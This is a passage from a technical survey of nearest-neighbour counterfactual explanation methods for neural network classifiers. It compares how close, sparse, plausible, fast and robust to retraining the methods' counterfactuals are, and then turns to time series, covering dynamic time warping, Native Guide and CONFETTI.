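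The 2022 benchmark has a smaller example of the same problem. NICE and the What-If Tool both return a plain neighbour, but NICE scales features by their range and the What-If Tool by their standard deviation. NICE's neighbour had the better average rank when Brughmans and colleagues measured distance with ranges (5.10 against 5.34), and the What-If Tool's did when they used standard deviations (4.96 against 5.37). Because each method ranked better under its own formula, this difference is weak evidence that either method is better. The larger differences depend less on the formula, since the rankings of all ten methods under four distance formulas had correlations above 0.9.

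In CEL, Furman and colleagues found a similar result for a different neighbour method, SACE. Its counterfactuals for single inputs were much farther from the original inputs than those of the other methods. CADEX, which adapts adversarial examples, produced the closest counterfactuals.

Pal and colleagues tried a version of DASH that also tests points made by copying single features from the nearest training example in the target class. It came within 5% of the best distance in 94.6% of cases, the same share as the original version, and took 11% longer. DASH apparently finds these simple changes without using the neighbour.

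#### How many features change

NICE was also among the best for sparsity in 2022. The version tuned for sparsity had an average rank of 1.42, compared with 5.17 for the plain neighbour. NICE did less well in the DASH test. For eight-layer networks on HELOC with L1 distance, the median number of changed features was 2 for DASH, 6 for NICE, 9 for DiCE and 20 for Wachter's method.

Typically, one of NICE's six changes was unnecessary: undoing it would have left the counterfactual valid. This can happen because NICE never undoes an earlier copy. It may copy a borrower's debt first, even if the next few copies would have been enough without it. A final pass that tries undoing each change would fix this with little extra computation.

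DiCE's sparsity varies a lot between tests. Furman and colleagues found that it changed the smallest share of features among the methods for single inputs. On HELOC, however, it changed more features than NICE did. Its sparsity seems to depend on the settings and data, so neither result supports a general ranking.

### Plausibility

In a 2022 comparison by Brughmans and colleagues, the plain neighbour had the best average plausibility rank on all four measures used. Its rank was 1.92, against 6.92 for DiCE, when plausibility was measured by the average distance to the five nearest training examples. But this measure favours stored examples, because each counts as its own neighbour. On the IM1 measure, the ranks were 3.49 and 4.62. The plausibility measures, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.75, agreed with each other much less than the distance measures did.

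Brughmans and colleagues also checked whether a counterfactual for one classifier was valid for the other, on the theory that plausible points should depend less on the particular model. For counterfactuals found with the neural network and tested on the random forest, these are the shares that stayed valid:

| Method | Also valid for the random forest |
|---|---|
| Plain neighbour (NICE) | 94.3% |
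| Plain neighbour (What-If Tool) | 85.6% |
| NICE tuned for distance | 68.7% |
| DiCE | 54.9% |
| GeCo | 47.6% |
| SEDC | 45.6% |
| Prototype method | 43.5% |

The 94.3% is less surprising given that plain NICE returns only training examples whose recorded label is the target class, and the forest had already been trained to assign those examples to that class. The What-If Tool ignores labels, which probably explains most of the difference between the two figures.

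When the researchers swapped the two classifiers, the plain neighbours' lead over DiCE shrank to 4.9 percentage points. The neural network agreed with the forest on 80.9% of the plain neighbours found for the forest and on 76.0% of DiCE's counterfactuals. DiCE's failed searches don't lower its score, because it found a counterfactual for only 63.3% of the forest queries, so the 76.0% can't include the failures. Plain neighbours did better than DiCE in both directions, but the size of their lead depended heavily on which model was used as the second one.

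Most of the advantage in plausibility seems to disappear once a program starts editing the neighbour. In the DASH test with eight-layer networks and L1 distance, NICE's hybrids and DASH's counterfactuals were about equally far from their five nearest training examples on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, HELOC, NICE's were clearly closer, with a median distance of 0.29 against 0.42. With L2 distance, that difference was almost gone (0.29 against 0.30). DASH has no plausibility term, so this is a weak result for the hybrids.

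It's harder to draw a conclusion from CEL. In their summary, Furman and colleagues credit SACE with the "strongest manifold adherence", meaning its counterfactuals stay closest to the data. But when they discuss log-density, their main plausibility measure, they praise PPCEF and CCHVAE instead. PPCEF has an advantage on this measure because it uses a normalising flow, the same kind of model CEL uses to measure density. Stored examples have a similar advantage when researchers measure the distance to training data.

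The 2022 benchmark's results also conflict with that summary. Keane and Smyth's method had the worst plausibility rank of the ten methods, at 6.66. Its failures worsened that rank but cannot fully explain it, because even if every failure had counted as rank 10, the method would have averaged about 4.7 on the queries where it succeeded, well behind the plain neighbour's 3.10. The two benchmarks use different code, data and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. Neither CEL result measures how plausible a plain neighbour is, because Keane and Smyth's method does not return real examples unchanged.

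### Running time

Brughmans and colleagues gave every method access only to the classifier's outputs, so that all ten had the same information. DiCE and the prototype method therefore had to estimate gradients by running the classifier many times, and the researchers acknowledged that both would be faster if given the gradients. In the DASH test, DiCE had gradients and took a median of 0.001 seconds, compared with an average of 131 seconds in 2022. Different computers, datasets and code account for some of this difference, and averages are more sensitive than medians to a few slow queries. But DiCE was also faster than NICE in the DASH test, which reverses their earlier ranking.

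The 2022 figures remain relevant for classifiers without gradients. For random forests, finding the plain neighbour took 0.06 seconds on average and DiCE took 34 minutes.

The prototype method was also slow in CEL, where it averaged 474 seconds and was the slowest of the methods for single inputs. CCHVAE took 11.7 seconds.

NICE's median time in the DASH test was 0.023 seconds, but its times also varied widely between datasets. With L1 distance and 32-layer networks, it took about 0.03 seconds on COMPAS but 2.35 seconds on Give Me Some Credit, which has 120,000 training examples and where DASH took 0.08 seconds. With two-layer networks, NICE took only 0.09 seconds on Give Me Some Credit. Measuring distances takes no longer for a deeper network, so the extra time almost certainly comes from running the network on all the training examples again for every query. Saving the candidate set would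 avoid most of it.

Exact solvers slowed down much more as the networks got deeper. Pal and colleagues ran the two mixed-integer methods of Mohammadi and colleagues on the shallower networks, again with 60 seconds per case. With L1 distance, the method that searches within gradually larger distances did as follows:

| Layers | Found a valid counterfactual | Proved the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
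| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% |

The method that directly minimises the distance almost never found a counterfactual for networks with eight layers. NICE and DASH each succeeded in at least 95% of cases at every depth.

DASH is fast only when there are few features. Pal and colleagues also tested it with an eight-layer network on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With L1 distance, DASH took a median of 62 seconds and NICE took 0.75, but DASH's counterfactuals were closer, at a median distance of 8.9 against 11.8. FAB was faster than both and found closer counterfactuals, with a distance of 7.9 in 0.17 seconds. FAB has no rules about which changes are permitted, but this was no longer a disadvantage because any pixel could change in that test.

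## Does the explanation stay valid after the network is retrained?

The explanation often becomes invalid after retraining, because the proof of validity covers only the network used to filter the examples. In published tests, between 18% and 95% of the old network's nearest neighbours stayed in the target class after retraining, depending on the data and the kind of retraining. A stricter search, which accepts only examples that are in the target class by some margin, raised this to between 98% and 100%. However, its guarantee covers only small changes to the weights, and retraining from scratch usually makes much larger ones.

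The lender's network gives the income term a weight of 1 and the debt term a weight of −1. For C, at (0.6, 0.55), the output before the logistic function is 0.05, just on the approved side. Suppose retraining on recent loans changes these weights to 0.95 and −1.05. C's output becomes 0.95 × 0.6 − 1.05 × 0.55 = −0.0075, which is on the refused side. If the applicant has spent a year reaching C's scores, the lender will now refuse her. Searching again would give her a valid counterfactual for the new network, but she would have to start over. The lender could promise to judge her by the old network, if it is willing to keep using it.

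### Letting every weight move

Jiang and colleagues look for counterfactuals that stay valid when retraining changes the network's weights and biases. They set a limit δ on how far any single weight or bias may move. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if every network within that limit assigns it to the target class.

A program can't run all of these networks, because there are infinitely many, but it can replace each weight with an interval that extends δ to either side of its present value. Jiang and colleagues call the result an interval abstraction. For a fixed input, it produces an interval of outputs instead of a single output. If even the lower end of that interval belongs to the target class, every network within the limit assigns the input to that class.

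Take δ = 0.05 and keep the biases at zero. In the lender's network, one hidden unit gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of 0. These become [0.95, 1.05] and [−0.05, 0.05], and the weights of the debt unit widen in the same way. The lower end for C comes from choosing the values that hurt C most:

- income unit: 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.5425
- debt unit: 0.05 × 0.6 + 1.05 × 0.55 = 0.6075
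- output: 0.95 × 0.5425 − 1.05 × 0.6075 = −0.1225

The upper end is 0.2225, so some networks within the limit approve C and others reject it. C therefore fails the test. B passes because its lower end is 0.0625.

For this network, the lower end works out to

x₁ − x₂ − 3δ(x₁ + x₂)

for any applicant like those on file. Setting it to zero gives the largest δ that each candidate can withstand:

| Candidate | Output now | Lower end at δ = 0.05 | Largest δ it withstands | L1 distance |
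|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | −0.1225 | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.067 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.535 | 0.212 | 1.00 |

The closest possible counterfactual is fragile because it lies on the boundary, where x₁ = x₂, and the formula there gives a lower end below zero for any positive δ.

The definition by Jiang and colleagues covers biases as well as weights. If the three biases can also move by 0.05, every lower end drops by another 0.15. B then fails, and only D is left. So a guarantee for "δ = 0.05" is incomplete unless it also specifies which parameters can move.

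A stricter version of the definition also requires the query itself to keep its class under every allowed change to the network. Otherwise, the applicant might make a large change when the new network would have approved her anyway. Her upper end is −0.135, so every network within the limit still refuses her. Jiang and colleagues treat this check as optional.

In deeper networks, combining intervals one unit at a time again gives very loose limits. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs, with the input fixed and the weights free to vary, and use a solver to find the lowest possible output. With more than two classes, the target class passes if its lowest output is at least as high as the highest output of every other class. This test is stricter than necessary, because there may be no single network that produces both extremes.

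### The robust search

RNCE, the search that Jiang and colleagues build on this test, works as follows:

1. Build the same candidate set as the plain search and sort it into a k-d tree.
2. Take the nearest candidate and test whether it is Δ-robust. If it fails, take the next nearest, and so on.
3. Return the first that passes, optionally after a line search that accepts only Δ-robust points.

For the refused applicant and δ = 0.05, the search skips C and returns B. The optional line search then reaches (0.715, 0.52) and shortens the distance from 0.55 to 0.495.

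The earlier proof still works when the candidate set is restricted to stored examples that are Δ-robust. Any example the search returns is then valid for every network within the limit, including the present one. The search returns an example as long as the candidate set isn't empty. When δ = 0, RNCE is the same as the plain search. As δ grows, the candidate set shrinks, and above δ = 0.212 the lender's search has no candidates left.

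A program can also test every stored example in advance and build the tree from those that pass. Jiang and colleagues timed both options on the Adult data. For 100 queries, testing as needed took 8 seconds and testing in advance took 60. For all of the roughly 15,500 people in the unfavourable class, testing as needed took 1,306 seconds, while testing in advance still took 60. A lender that has to explain every refusal would therefore save time by testing in advance.

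### How many counterfactuals survive

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing δ. First, they continued training the network on a tenth of the new data and measured how far the parameters moved. The largest change averaged between 0.04 and 0.091, depending on the dataset. Second, they raised δ until every counterfactual in a validation set was still valid after retraining, which gave 0.02 on all four datasets.

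Their benchmark used small networks, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons, trained on half of each dataset. They produced 15 retrained networks per dataset in three ways: training from scratch on all the data, training from scratch on the original half with 1% removed, and continuing to train on a tenth of the other half. They explained 20 queries with each method and repeated this five times. The table shows how often the retrained networks still assigned the counterfactual to the target class. The versions with a robustness test use δ = 0.02.

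| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neighbour | 76.1% | 43.3% | 88.9% | 35.9% |
| RNCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact solver | 48.5% | 25.6% | 63.3% | 22.0% |
| Exact solver with robustness test | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient search | 51.0% | 26.5% | 75.8% | 20.5% |
| Gradient search with robustness test | 100% | 86.9% | 100% | 100% |

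Without a robustness test, the plain neighbour stayed valid more often than the other two methods' counterfactuals on every dataset, probably because it tends to lie farther from the boundary. It may also help that most of the networks were retrained on almost all the same examples. Even so, nearly two in three plain neighbours became invalid on HELOC.

RNCE fixed this, but its counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs, as the next table shows. The figures follow the same dataset order, and LOF is the local outlier factor.

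| Method | Average L1 distance | Average LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neighbour | 0.032, 0.028, 0.029, 0.053 | 1.34, 1.30, 1.23, 1.05 |
| RNCE | 0.057, 0.039, 0.040, 0.083 | 1.32, 1.26, 1.07, 1.04 |
| Exact solver with robustness test | 0.021, 0.035, 0.022, 0.031 | 1.65, 1.68, 1.48, 1.94 |
| Gradient search with robustness test | 0.048, 0.055, 0.032, 0.049 | 1.47, 3.04, 1.79, 1.32 |

RNCE's counterfactuals were 38% to 78% farther away than plain neighbours but no less plausible. The exact solver with a robustness test repeats its search, allowing a larger distance each time, until the result passes the test. Its counterfactuals were closer than even the plain neighbours on three of the four datasets, but their outlier scores were clearly worse. Counterfactuals from both methods almost always stayed valid after retraining, so the choice between them depends on whether distance or plausibility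 matters more.

The robustness test is very strict. At δ = 0.02, only 0% to 22% of the plain neighbours passed, yet 36% to 89% stayed valid after actual retraining. RNCE therefore rejects many examples that would have stayed valid.

Using the larger δ roughly doubled RNCE's distances again without improving survival, which was already 100%. Jiang and colleagues' description of plausibility as comparable at this setting holds on three datasets but not on Adult, where the outlier score rose from 1.32 to 2.78. The few people in Adult who passed the stricter test were apparently unusual.

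RNCE also took much longer with the larger values of δ. For 20 queries, it took 3 to 33 seconds with δ = 0.02 and 48 to 671 seconds with the larger values, because it had to test many neighbours before one passed. The exact solver with the same test took at most 37 seconds, and the plain search took at most half a second.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two problems with three classes. Plain neighbours stayed valid after retraining in 75% of cases on a dataset of iris flowers, but in only 18.1% on Californian house prices. The neighbours chosen by RNCE stayed valid in every case on both datasets.

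### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof doesn't guarantee the 100% validity measured in these tests because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, retraining from scratch can move the weights farther than any δ chosen in advance. They also chose δ = 0.02 by raising it until the counterfactuals in the validation set stayed valid, so a good result on similar retrained networks is unsurprising.

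The distance between two networks' weights can be a poor measure of how differently they behave. Suppose retraining swaps the lender's two hidden units, so that the unit that handled income now handles debt and vice versa. The output weights swap too, from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Each changes by 2, 40 times the δ in the worked example, but the new network makes the same decisions as the old one.

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much retraining changes a network's parameters in practice. They trained networks on half of each of four datasets and found 50 counterfactuals per dataset using the exact solver with a robustness test. The guarantee covered parameter changes up to δ, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. After they retrained on all the data, the largest parameter changes were between 0.07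 and 1.28. These exceeded δ on every dataset, by a factor of more than 25 on one of them, so the guarantee no longer applied to any of the counterfactuals, but all of them were still valid.

The best independent evidence on RNCE comes from Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?* They started with five networks on each of four datasets and changed each network in eight ways:

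- different random starting weights
- training data resampled from the original
- some training data removed
- new training data added
- some labels flipped
- different training settings
- a different number of layers or neurons
- small random changes to the parameters

With 25 networks of each kind, this made 1,000 changed networks per dataset. RNCE's δ was only 0.005. These are the average results:

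| Dataset | Plain neighbour still valid | RNCE still valid | RNCE's extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.8% | 98.5% | 1% |
| Diabetes | 85.9% | 97.9% | 11% |
| Wine quality | 82.0% | 98.9% | 19% |
| HELOC | 83.1% | 99.2% | 10% |

At least 95% of RNCE's counterfactuals stayed valid for every kind of change and dataset, but its guarantee covered almost none of these networks. On two of the datasets, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how much parameters differed between networks with different starting weights and resampled training data. The largest differences were between 0.62 and 0.96, more than 100 times RNCE's δ. They conclude that RNCE's success reflects how they retrained the networks, and that other kinds of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

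The guarantee is meant for small parameter changes, which were the mildest of the eight changes. They altered about 1% of the networks' predictions on test data, while resampling the training data altered nearly 5%.

Plain neighbours stayed valid much more often here than in the earlier benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. On HELOC, 83% survived, compared with 36% in that benchmark. The networks, training procedures and kinds of change all differed, and some of the eight changes tested here were mild. The survival rate clearly depends a lot on how the network was trained and what changes, so a lender would have to measure it on its own networks.

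### Searching between the robust neighbours

A robust neighbour is often farther from the query than it needs to be. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) presents PROPLACE, which looks for a closer point with the same guarantee. PROPLACE finds the nearest few Δ-robust examples and searches all weighted averages of these examples and the query. For the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.7), with B and D as the robust examples, it searches the triangle whose corners are the applicant, B and D.

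PROPLACE alternates between two problems. It keeps a list of networks, which at first contains only the present one.

1. Find the closest point in the region that every network on the list assigns to the target class.
2. Find the network within the limit δ that gives this point the lowest output. If even this network assigns it to the target class, return the point. Otherwise, add the network to the list and go back to step 1.

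In the example, step 1 first finds a point on the present boundary, such as (0.55, 0.55). The worst network for it has the output 0.85x₁ − 1.15x₂, which is well below zero there. PROPLACE adds this network to the list and finds (0.6325, 0.4675), which passes. The table compares this point with the other options for δ = 0.05:

| Search | Point | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| RNCE | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.55 |
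| RNCE with line search | (0.715, 0.52) | 0.495 |
| PROPLACE | (0.6325, 0.4675) | 0.465 |
| Closest Δ-robust point anywhere | (0.4, 0.296) | 0.404 |

Like RNCE, PROPLACE is sound, and it is complete if at least one stored example is Δ-robust. It also provably stops after finitely many rounds, but the upper bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features the bound could easily be 10²⁰, which is too large to be useful for estimating running time.

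In tests on the four datasets from the RNCE benchmark, with 50 queries each, all of PROPLACE's counterfactuals stayed valid in 20 retrained networks. They were 21% to 28% closer to the query than those of RobX, another method that uses robust neighbours. The exact solver with a robustness test found even closer counterfactuals than PROPLACE on two datasets and about equally close ones on the other two, but its outlier scores were higher, at 1.69 to 2.48 against 1.04 to 1.24. PROPLACE therefore seems to be a good compromise, although its counterfactuals are no longer real people.

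### Judging a network by its outputs

Another approach limits how much the network's outputs change, but not how much its weights do. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) assumes that retraining produces a random network. Across retrainings, the network's score at any point averages to the present score, and it varies little where there are data. The score also never changes faster than some rate γ per unit of distance.

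They then measure a counterfactual's "stability" by drawing k random points xᵢ near it and averaging

m(xᵢ) − γ · (distance from x to xᵢ),

where m is the present network's score. A counterfactual is stable if the points around it score highly too. If R is the stability, the new network's score is at least R − ε with probability at least

1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²s²)),

where γₘ is the present network's own steepest rate, s is the spread of the random points and ε is a margin of the user's choice.

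For the lender's network, the steepest rate in L2 distance is 0.354. Suppose that new networks are no steeper and that stability is calculated from 1,000 points with a spread of 0.1, as in the paper's experiments. B's score is 0.56 and its stability is 0.518. With ε = 0.015, the theorem guarantees that B's new score is above 0.50 with a probability of at least 99.6%. C's stability is only 0.468, so C fails again.

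The 99.6% guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the theorem also requires the new network's average score around B to differ from the present network's by less than half of ε, here 0.0075. The probability accounts only for chance in drawing the random points, and drawing more of them can bring it as close to 100% as one likes. So the theorem mainly shows that if the average score around B hardly changes, B's own score can't fall far. Whether retraining leaves that average nearly unchanged has to be tested empirically.

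In practice, γ is usually unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace the term containing it with the difference in score between x and xᵢ. This makes the measure easy to compute but gives up the theorem. Their neighbour search, T-Rex:NN, goes through the nearest candidates and returns the first whose stability is above a threshold. They tested it on 50 networks retrained with different starting weights:

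| Dataset | Plain neighbour still valid | T-Rex:NN still valid | L1 distance, plain | L1 distance, T-Rex:NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 51.1% | 84.0% | 1.91 | 2.50 |
| German credit | 95.3% | 100% | 7.05 | 10.13 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 70.5% | 100% | 0.39 | 2.22 |

On the heart data, the robust neighbours were more than five times as far away, and the outlier test flagged about two thirds of them. They were all real examples, but examples far from the boundary can also be far from most of the data. RNCE had the same problem on Adult with a large δ.

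RobX uses a similar measure, the average score of nearby points minus the standard deviation of those scores. It was the most reliable method in the tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under every kind of change on every dataset, and with the milder of two settings they were only 12% to 23% farther from the input than plain neighbours. RobX was slightly more reliable than the method with the strongest proof, although it has no guarantee for a range of weights.

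No method can protect a counterfactual against every possible change to the network. Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual, someone could design a network that makes it invalid but differs from the present network only at or around that point. Every guarantee therefore has to rule out some networks in advance.

### Testing a sample of networks

Marzari and colleagues prove that deciding whether networks within a given δ classify an input differently is NP-complete. They instead draw random networks within that limit and run each one on the input. If all n classify it as approved, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of all networks within the limit would do the same. For R = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, about 1,378 networks are enough, however large the networks are.

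This is a weaker guarantee than Δ-robustness, but in some cases the difference hardly matters. At (0.6, 0.45), the lower end for δ = 0.05 is −0.0075, so the point isn't Δ-robust. But a network classifies it as refused only if nearly all six weights move almost as far as they can in the worst direction, which happens in far fewer than one in a million random networks. Roughly one random network in nine classifies C as refused, so such a network would appear in the sample almost immediately.

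Because it rejects fewer points, the sampling method found counterfactuals 10% to 64% closer than the exact solver with a robustness test did. After retraining, all of its counterfactuals stayed valid on three datasets, and 94% did on the fourth. The method did much worse in tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba. On the breast cancer data, an average of 58.5% of its counterfactuals stayed valid, and 11% did when the starting weights changed. Random networks close to the current one are evidently a poor substitute for retrained ones.

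A more direct test is to retrain the network in advance. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents a method for this called BetaRCE. The user specifies which changes to expect, such as new data or different training settings. BetaRCE trains a set of networks with such changes and counts how many assign the counterfactual to the target class. From this count it computes a lower limit for the share of all such networks that would do so. If the limit is too low, it moves the counterfactual and tests it again. It uses the same set of networks for all queries.

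If 32 networks are sampled, a counterfactual must be valid on all of them to show with 95% confidence that it would be valid on at least 90% of such networks. The lower limit is then about 94%, but it falls to about 88% if the counterfactual fails on one network. Kostrzewa and Zięba used these settings, with networks trained on resampled data. On average, 97.0% to 99.3% of the counterfactuals stayed valid, and the share was at least 91% for every kind of change, including the kinds that the 32 networks didn't cover.

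This test also works as a filter for the nearest-neighbour search. The lender would run the current network and the 32 others on every stored example, keep the examples that all 33 approve, and return the nearest one. This requires no solver and no access to the weights. Training 32 networks as small as those in these tests takes little compute.

### Work from 2026

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also starts from a set of plausible networks. It trains a generator of counterfactuals on the networks' average score, and the user sets the minimum average a counterfactual should reach. A higher minimum gives more robust counterfactuals, and the user can change it without retraining the generator.

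*ElliCE* (2026) addresses the problem that the distance between two models' weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. It considers all models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one, and represents them with an ellipsoid in weight space. The ellipsoid is long in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit, and short in others. A box of equal width around every weight describes these models badly because it ignores this difference. For linear models, a formula gives the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid assigns to a counterfactual, so testing a stored example takes a single calculation.

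Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, work with networks that have a probability distribution over their weights. An update lowers the probability of the target class by at most 2√(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the update, a standard measure of how much they differ. In their example, each update added 1% of a breast cancer dataset, K was at most 0.0005, and the guaranteed probability stayed above 96%.

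Nobody knows K until after the update, and by then it is easier to run the new network on the counterfactual. A lender could decide in advance to allow only updates with a small K, but a K of about 0.1 is enough to reduce a guaranteed 95% to 50%, and the paper's example covers only very small updates.

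## How does the method work on time series and images?

The proof of validity applies unchanged to time series and images, because it does not depend on what type of data the stored examples are.

The explanations tend to be worse for time series and images, for two reasons. The usual distance formulas can be badly misleading on such data, and even a well-chosen neighbour differs from the query at almost every reading or pixel. A cardiologist who sees a patient's normal heartbeat next to someone else's abnormal one learns that the network classifies the second as abnormal, but not which part of it matters.

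### When a signal is slightly shifted

Suppose a network classifies heartbeats, each stored as eight readings, and the query is 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The table compares it with two stored series:

| Stored series | Readings | L1 distance | Time-warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same beat, one step later | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| A flat line | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

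Under L1 distance, the beat is closer to a signal with no heartbeat than to the same beat shifted one step later. The same is true under L2, where the distances are 4 and 5.7 respectively. Images have the same problem, because moving a handwritten digit two pixels to the right changes the pixels all along its edges.

Dynamic time warping compares the shapes instead. It can match one reading to several in the other series, as long as the matches never go back in time. Let D(i, j) be the smallest total difference when matching the first i readings of q with the first j readings of s. Then

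D(i, j) = |qᵢ − sⱼ| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)).

For the shifted beat, the program matches peak with peak and zeros with zeros, so the total is 0. For the flat line, it has to match the peak with a zero, which adds 4 to the total.

Comparing two series of 500 readings with time warping takes 250,000 steps instead of 500 subtractions. Time warping also breaks the triangle inequality. The flat line (0, 0, 0, 0) is at distance 4 from (0, 4, 0, 0), which is at distance 0 from (0, 4, 4, 0), but the flat line is at distance 8 from (0, 4, 4, 0). So the earlier bound on how much farther away the neighbour can be than the closest possible counterfactual no longer holds. An ordinary k-d tree may also miss the true nearest neighbour, because two series can differ greatly at one time step and still be close under time warping.

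In their survey of counterfactuals for time series, *What-If Explanations Over Time*, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) suggest time warping when the timing of a pattern can vary. Time warping would be a poor choice if a diagnosis depends on the delay between two peaks, because it would hide differences in that delay.

### Distance inside the network

The other remedy is to compare what the network computes from two inputs rather than the inputs themselves. Suppose the heartbeat network has a layer with a single unit that outputs the highest reading. This unit outputs 4 for both the query and the shifted beat, and 0 for the flat line. The query is therefore at distance 0 from the shifted beat and 4 from the flat line, as with time warping. Image networks do something similar on a larger scale by applying the same pattern detectors across the whole image and then pooling the results.

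*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, compares images by the L2 distance between their outputs at the network's second-to-last layer. It then divides this distance by the query's distance from the average training image in the same layer. The researchers also define a version that compares pixels directly, but they used the internal layer in their experiments because it has fewer dimensions and separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. With the plain neighbour search, scoring one image against the other classes of CIFAR-100 took about 9 milliseconds.

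*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* tested both the plain search and NICE's copying. The plain search returns the internal output of a real training image, so the program can look up that image and show it. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, but the search returned training images of 2s that were closer to the 8 than any 3 was. NICE instead mixes the internal outputs of two images. Its counterfactuals were closer for familiar CIFAR-10 images, with an average score of 0.14 against 0.32 for the plain search. However, the mixture is valid only as an input to the last layer, and there may be no image that produces it.

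An internal distance also leaves out any difference between inputs that the network's internal representation does not capture. In the heartbeat example, a series that stays at 4 throughout is at distance 0 from the query, although a cardiologist would not consider the two similar.

### Copying one segment

Using a better distance measure gives a better neighbour, but that neighbour still differs from the query almost everywhere. Copying only some of its values into the query, as NICE does for tables, leaves more of the query unchanged. In a time series, copying scattered readings would produce spikes, so it makes more sense to copy a continuous stretch.

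Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, introduced a method called Native Guide that does this:

1. Find the query's nearest unlike neighbour.
2. Find the short segment of the neighbour that most influences the network's decision.
3. Copy that segment into the query at the same position.
4. If the network doesn't assign the result to the new class, use a longer segment and try again.

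For the second step, they use a class activation map. The networks they explain slide filters along the series, which gives one curve aₖ(t) per filter. The network averages each curve over time and adds up the averages with weights wₖ to get the score for a class. Adding first and averaging afterwards gives the same score, so

score = average over t of Σₖ wₖaₖ(t).

The sum inside the average is the activation map, which shows how much each time step contributes to the score. The program picks the segment where the map is largest. For other types of network, importance scores from a separate explanation method can replace the map.

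Suppose a simple network calls a heartbeat abnormal if readings 3 to 6 average less than 1, and the importance scores rank readings 4 and 5 highest, followed by 6. For a normal query, the method goes as follows:

| Series | Readings | Average of readings 3–6 | Network's class | Readings changed | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0, 1, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | normal | – | – |
| Neighbour | 1, 2, 3, 0, −1, 0, 3, 2 | 0.5 | abnormal | 8 | 10 |
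| Copy readings 4–5 | 0, 1, 4, 0, −1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | normal | 2 | 4 |
| Copy readings 4–6 | 0, 1, 4, 0, −1, 0, 2, 1 | 0.75 | abnormal | 3 | 5 |

The final series changes three readings instead of eight, and the cardiologist can see where to look.

As with NICE, the copying must end in a valid result, because a segment as long as the whole series turns the query into the neighbour. This holds even if the program chooses a completely different segment at each length, since there is only one segment of full length. It again requires the program to pick the neighbour by the network's prediction, not by the neighbour's recorded label.

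#### Neighbours that don't line up

Copying a segment to the same position assumes the two series line up. Using time warping to find the neighbour can make misalignment worse, because the neighbour's pattern may come several steps later. The segment then lands in the wrong place, or it has to be very long before the class changes.

Blending two series can also produce one that resembles neither. *Info-CELS* (2024) describes a method that learns which time steps matter and moves the query towards its nearest unlike neighbour mostly at those steps. If the query peaks at reading 3 and the neighbour at reading 5, moving the query halfway gives two peaks of half the height. Delaney and colleagues mention a form of averaging based on time warping that would keep a single peak.

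#### The first tests

Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the plain neighbour and Wachter's method on five datasets, using a convolutional network. They chose neighbours by L2 distance, although they think time warping is often more appropriate. Native Guide and Wachter's method both produced counterfactuals significantly closer to the query than the neighbour was, in L1 and L2 distance. However, the largest change at any single time step was consistently larger for Wachter's counterfactuals than for the neighbour, probably because of erratic spikes.

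They also ran four outlier detectors on the results. These are the shares flagged on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset:

| Detector | Native Guide | Wachter |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 26% | 28% |
| Local outlier factor | 2% | 22% |
| One-class SVM | 16% | 50% |
| One-class SVM on a transformed series | 13% | 44% |

Across all five datasets, Native Guide had the lower share in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie. This is fairly strong evidence that its counterfactuals were more plausible than Wachter's, though the detectors' results vary too much for any single percentage to be very informative. The training sets also had only 20 to 100 series, so there were often few neighbours to choose from.

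### CONFETTI

Many recordings have several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor, and copying a segment of every channel may change far more than necessary. CONFETTI, presented in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025), begins much like Native Guide and then removes some of the changes.

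CONFETTI first keeps the stored series that the network assigns to a different class from the query's and finds the k nearest to the query. It then returns the closest of these whose assigned class has a probability of at least θ according to the network. If none meets this threshold, CONFETTI stops and returns nothing.

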